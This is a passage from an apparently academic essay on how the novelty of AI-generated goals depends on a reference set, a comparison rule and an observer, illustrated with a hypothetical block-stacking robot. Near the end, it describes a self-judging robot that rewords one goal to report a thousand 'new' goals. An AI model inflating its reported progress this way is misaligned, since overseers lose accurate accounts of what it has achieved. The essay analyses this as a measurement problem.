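A believer in absolute novelty could reply that something outside the goals determines the choice for us. The most promising candidates are history, causes and the ability to predict, and each leads to an objection to one of the premises.

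### All of history as the reference set

The first premise leaves the reference set open, but the obvious choice may seem to be every goal anyone has ever had. On this view, a goal is genuinely new if nobody has had it before, even though we don't know everything that people have tried.

This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a machine has invented something, but the result depends on what "all of history" includes. Suppose a toddler once left a block standing on its edge by accident. If the history includes everything that has happened to blocks, the goal "balance a block on its edge" was already old. If it includes only goals that somebody has pursued, the toddler's accident doesn't count. If it also includes goals that somebody has described without pursuing them, one line in a forgotten novel would be enough to make the goal old. Historians could in principle find out about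 the accident and the novel, but they would still have to decide whether either of them counts.

Even within a single robot's history, how new a goal is depends on the baseline. Banzhaf and colleagues judge novelty against the observer's current model and concepts, but Soros and colleagues report that Tim Taylor suggested using those from the start of the run. Suppose the observer's concepts at first covered only facts about pairs of blocks, and the observer had to extend them to facts about single blocks when the robot first set a goal about tilt. The robot now sets a goal about a block's temperature. This is only innovation relative to the current concepts, which already cover facts about single blocks, but it is emergence relative to the original ones.

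### Similarity, causes and effects

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defended something close to the second premise in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander might compare the bags by shape and colour, but the pilot cares more about their weight, and the passengers care about their destinations and owners. Which two bags are most alike therefore depends on who is comparing them and why.

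Goodman said the same about repetition. Someone who keeps hitting a tennis ball against a barn door is repeating one behaviour, although the movements vary widely. Whether a second experiment repeats the first depends on a theory about which differences matter. The blocks robot also never moves its arm exactly the same way twice, so we need a rule to tell when it is repeating a goal. The ugly duckling theorem shows that we can't avoid choosing such a rule by counting every shared property equally.

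Goodman also argued that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. The same is true of "new". If we compare towers by height and check against the robot's log, "stack four is new" means only that the log contains no tower of four. That statement doesn't mention an observer, and it is true for everybody.

The best objection to the second premise is that some goals differ in their causes and effects, which aren't up to us. Balancing a block on its edge requires the robot to respond to tilt, and a robot that can't will fail however we classify the goal. Where a goal came from is also a causal matter. Some researchers define creative autonomy partly as independence from a programmer's instructions, and Soros and colleagues ask what a system would have to be independent of to count as open-ended.

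Causal facts limit which rules are sensible, but they don't determine a single rule. A red tower and a blue tower also have different effects, because they reflect different light. That difference usually doesn't matter, but if a door opens only when a camera sees a red tower, the tower's color determines whether the robot can leave the room. Similarly, a robot that discovers edge-balancing through practice still depends on its designer for its arm, blocks and learning method, so someone has to decide how much dependence is too much.

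A defender of absolute novelty could propose that the differences that matter are those with the most far-reaching effects. This rule is useful for many purposes, but comparing how many later goals each goal leads to requires another rule for when two goals are the same. "Balance one on its edge" might lead to rows of dominoes and then to chain reactions, while "stack nineteen" leads mainly to "stack twenty". But if every extra block makes a new goal, "stack nineteen" leads to as many new goals as there are spare blocks.

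### Better and worse predictors

The third premise seems to treat all observers as equals, although some of them predict much better than others. Suppose three observers forecast the height of the robot's next tower and the tilt of its next block, with these average errors:

| Observer | Error in height | Error in tilt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 block | 40° |
| B | 3 blocks | 10° |
| C | 5 blocks | 60° |

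C predicts both height and tilt less accurately than A and B, so we have no reason to use C to measure how predictable the robot is. But A is better at heights and B is better at tilt, so to choose between them we have to decide how many degrees of error in tilt are as bad as an error of one block in height. An ideal universal predictor wouldn't remove the need for a choice, because no program can compute its predictions exactly and they still depend on which programming language we choose.

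The observer who predicts best can be the wrong one to judge whether a goal is new. A teacher might foresee every discovery a pupil will make in the next month, but the discoveries will still be new to the pupil. If C is the learner whose progress we want to follow, we need to know about C's poor predictions. The objection therefore rules out some observers for some purposes, but it doesn't show that one observer is right for every purpose.

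### Relative does not mean subjective

The argument seems sound, but it doesn't make novelty a matter of opinion. Velocity is relative too. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Anyone can measure either speed, and the measurement can be wrong.

A relative property also doesn't require anyone to be watching. The first organism with many cells was different in that way from every earlier organism, although nobody was there to notice. Strictly speaking, then, a new goal doesn't have to be new to anyone. It has to be new relative to a reference set and a rule, and "observer" is a convenient name for whatever supplies them. The set and rule could be a log and a short program, or a standard that nobody has thought of yet.

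The comparison with velocity has a limit. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, but there is no general way to work out from a goal's being new to the robot whether it is new to the designer. Two conversions do work:

- **From a larger set to a smaller one:** under the same rule, a goal that is new relative to a reference set is also new relative to any part of that set. This is why every idea that is new in history is also new to the person who has it.
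- **From a coarser rule to a finer one:** with the same reference set, a goal that is new under one rule is also new under any rule that makes further distinctions. If the robot has never done this kind of activity, it has never done this kind of activity with four blocks.

The second conversion helps to explain why "balance one on its edge" seems a bigger departure than "stack four". Relative to the robot's log, "stack four" is new if we compare goals by height but not if we compare them by kind of activity. "Balance one on its edge" is new by kind of activity, so it is also new under every finer rule. This lets us rank goals without measuring distance. The ranking is only partial because some rules are neither finer nor coarser than each other, such as comparing goals by the colours the arm touches and comparing them by the blocks' final positions.

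### Whether fixing an observer is enough

In a 2016 workshop talk, "The Role of Subjectivity in the Evaluation of Open-Endedness", Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros gave subjective judgement a part in deciding whether a system is open-ended. Their article with Joel Lehman the following year gives a good example of such judgement. Channon's system Geb had passed the activity test, but Stanley and colleagues wrote that it was "plain to anyone watching" that such systems were still far from matching nature. Creatures learned to chase one another or to grow faster, and little else seemed exciting. This led researchers to ask whether the test had missed the real issue.

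In this role, judgement complements measurement by helping researchers notice when they are measuring the wrong thing. Stanley and colleagues also think researchers can formalise some subjective notions, such as how impressive a design is. They suggest the field may have to give up on a foolproof objective measure, and point out that AI advanced without an agreed measure of intelligence.

Hughes and colleagues reply that open-endedness becomes objective once someone specifies the observer. Researchers can then prove theorems about it and run experiments, such as testing how well people predict what a system will do. Hughes and colleagues consider it an advantage that observers with different knowledge, abilities and timescales will judge the same system differently. Their observers can be individual people, companies, governments or AI systems.

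This answers the worry that nobody can measure open-endedness, but it doesn't make the choice of observer objective. Hughes and colleagues call that choice a free parameter. They give priority to human observers because they want systems to produce things people value, so their choice depends on a purpose. Both sides therefore leave room for judgement and differ mainly over where it enters.

"A human observer" is also too vague to define a measurement, since individual raters barely agreed about how creative the invented games were. Researchers in computational creativity have struggled with the same problem. Soros and colleagues quote a definition of that field as building systems whose behaviour "unbiased observers would deem to be creative", but they report that the field has no agreed standard measure. Jordanous (2025) draws the same comparison in *Measuring success in open ended-learning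 AI models* and says that success in open-ended learning is hard to measure in a psychologically valid way.

Part of the disagreement is about value rather than novelty. On a completely flat planet, the bicycle gears that Stanley and colleagues describe would impress nobody, but the first bicycle with gears would still have a mechanism that no earlier bicycle had. The example is good evidence that what counts as an innovation depends on what people care about, but weaker evidence that what counts as new also depends on it.

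### Measures that a system can outgrow

In "On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness" (2024), Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside the model that describes its behaviour, and therefore outside any measure based on that model. In their view, researchers should try to understand the mechanisms behind open-endedness rather than only quantify it.

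Their evidence comes from Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which the molecules are short programs. Stepney (2025), in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, explains that a Stringmol program needs another program to copy it. This allows parasites, which are copied by other programs but copy nothing in return. Stepney and Hickinbotham analysed eight long runs in which the programs were spread out in space. The runs were originally meant to test whether this arrangement protected the programs from parasites, and it did. But the programs also evolved a range of new behaviours in an arms race with the parasites. According to Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Stepney and Hickinbotham started with a general measure of evolutionary activity, then developed further measures for particular innovations in Stringmol.

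This is a convincing case for using more than one measure. General statistics can show that something useful keeps appearing but not what it is, as happened with Geb. A fixed measure still has some use after the system has outgrown it. If an observer's model covers only towers and the robot starts balancing blocks on their edges, the model's predictions will fail, and the observer can record that failure. But the observer can't tell what has changed, or whether the robot's next change is bigger.

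Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham, and think quantifying open-endedness is possible and important. Their definition avoids part of the problem because the observer's model keeps learning and only the loss is fixed. But a system can also change in ways the loss doesn't measure. If the loss covers only the heights of the blocks robot's towers, for example, it misses their tilt. A loss that compares every pixel of a camera image would include tilt, but also every shadow.

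A researcher who adds a measure during a study can design it to reward behaviour that has already impressed them. With eight runs, researchers could develop the new measure on four and test it on the other four. They should also apply it to recordings from before it was added, or a sudden rise in novelty might come from the new measure instead of the system. Lorantos and Spector share the doubt about predefined measures, but respond to it with a learned descriptor instead.

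### Four cases

The choice of observer is easiest to see in cases where the candidates disagree. Here are four situations involving the blocks robot:

- **Reinvention:** a robot in a sealed room, trained without any human text or games, starts throwing blocks through a ring.
- **Erased memory:** a robot that used to balance blocks on their edges loses its log, then sets itself the same goal again.
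- **Known program:** the designer has the complete program that generates the robot's goals but hasn't worked out what it will produce. It produces a goal that nobody has ever had.
- **Self-judgement:** a robot decides for itself which of its goals are new, by comparing their wording. It has often been told to "stack four" and now sets itself the goal "make a tower of four".

| Case | New to the robot? | New to the designer? | New to humanity? |
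|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvention | Yes | No | No |
| Erased memory | Yes, by its log | No | No |
| Known program | Yes | Yes, until the designer runs the program | Yes |
| Self-judgement | Yes, by its own rule | No | No |

To judge how inventive the robot is, we should compare its game with its own past. It arrived at the game without copying anyone, which is no less of an achievement because people already play basketball. For a history of games, humanity is the right observer. The designer's knowledge also matters, because the designer may know that the reward or the shape of the room made throwing almost inevitable.

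It's harder to credit the island agent with reinventing basketball, because its language model had learned from human text. An engineer could estimate how likely the model is to suggest the game by starting many copies with empty memories and asking each what to do with some cubes and a ring. If 30 in 100 suggest throwing the cubes through the ring, the goal carries only about 1.7 bits of surprise for somebody who knows the model, compared with about 10 bits if one in 1,000 does.

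Deleting the log changes what the robot can compare its goals with, but not what it has done. "The agent" could therefore mean either of two observers, the robot with its present memory or the robot with its whole past. The present memory is better for predicting what the robot will explore next. To find out whether it is running out of goals, we need its whole past, which the laboratory may have in a backup.

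Otherwise, an observer could count a goal as new just because it had forgotten it. If a robot lost its memory every night and set the same goal every morning for 30 days, it would log 30 new goals, while the laboratory would record one. The robot would also fail both conditions of the 2024 definition if it were the observer. The repeated goal never becomes harder to predict, so it isn't novel, and the robot never gets better at predicting it because it forgets everything overnight, so it isn't learnable.

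Deleting the log may also leave the robot's skills intact. If the robot needed 400 attempts to learn edge-balancing the first time and 20 after the deletion, the goal is new relative to its records but not to its trained network.

Researchers could use erasure as an experiment. If a robot returns to edge-balancing after nine of ten erasures, its design and surroundings reliably lead it there. If it returns only once, luck probably played a large part in the original discovery. The island study came close to this experiment because its thirteen copies had separate memories. Six of them discovered the mid-jump throw, so someone who had watched them would not be very surprised if a fourteenth did too.

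A program determines every goal it can produce, but its designer still has to do the computation to find out what those goals are. In the same way, someone who knows how to multiply doesn't already know the product of every pair of hundred-digit numbers.

Suppose the program needs a day to compute each goal. A designer who starts an identical computer at the same time will learn each goal no earlier than the robot sets it. A designer whose computer is ten times faster will know the first 100 goals after ten days, when the robot has set only ten. Although both designers know the program, only the second can predict the robot's goals for next month. If we measure novelty by the length of a description, the goals are hardly new to either designer, since "the program's hundredth goal" is a complete description.

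A goal that is new to humanity must also be new to the designer, who is part of humanity, unless we count people as knowing everything their programs imply. For oversight, how well the designer can actually predict the system matters most. Hughes and colleagues argue that people can guide an open-ended system only if they at least partly understand the significance of what it produces, and having the source code doesn't guarantee that understanding.

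Hughes and colleagues call a system a "proxy observer" when it observes itself and uses its judgements to improve, as AlphaGo did in training. They compare self-observation to a series of eureka moments, in which each idea surprises the person who has it and helps bring about the next. A robot could do something similar by checking each proposed goal against its log and practising only those it judges new.

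The robot may have the most complete record of its own past, but it can still be wrong about that past, for example if it reports that it has never built a tower of four when its log contains one. The robot in the table has a different fault, because it correctly applies a bad rule. It could reword one goal a thousand times and report a thousand new goals, and every report would be true by that rule.

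The 2024 definition requires the loss to stay fixed, which is difficult for a robot that observes itself because the same learning process can change both its goals and how it judges them. Before the run starts, engineers could freeze the part of the robot that judges novelty, which would meet the requirement at least approximately.

How much the robot's own judgement of novelty matters depends on what it is used for. Hughes and colleagues want a proxy observer to guide the system towards things that an outside observer will find novel and learnable. If people find the resulting goals repetitive, the proxy has failed, even if every goal was new by the proxy's own rule. A researcher studying how the robot's curiosity develops would care more about the robot's judgement. A goal that everyone in the laboratory has seen before might still change what the robot does next, and the researcher would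 need the robot's judgement to explain why.
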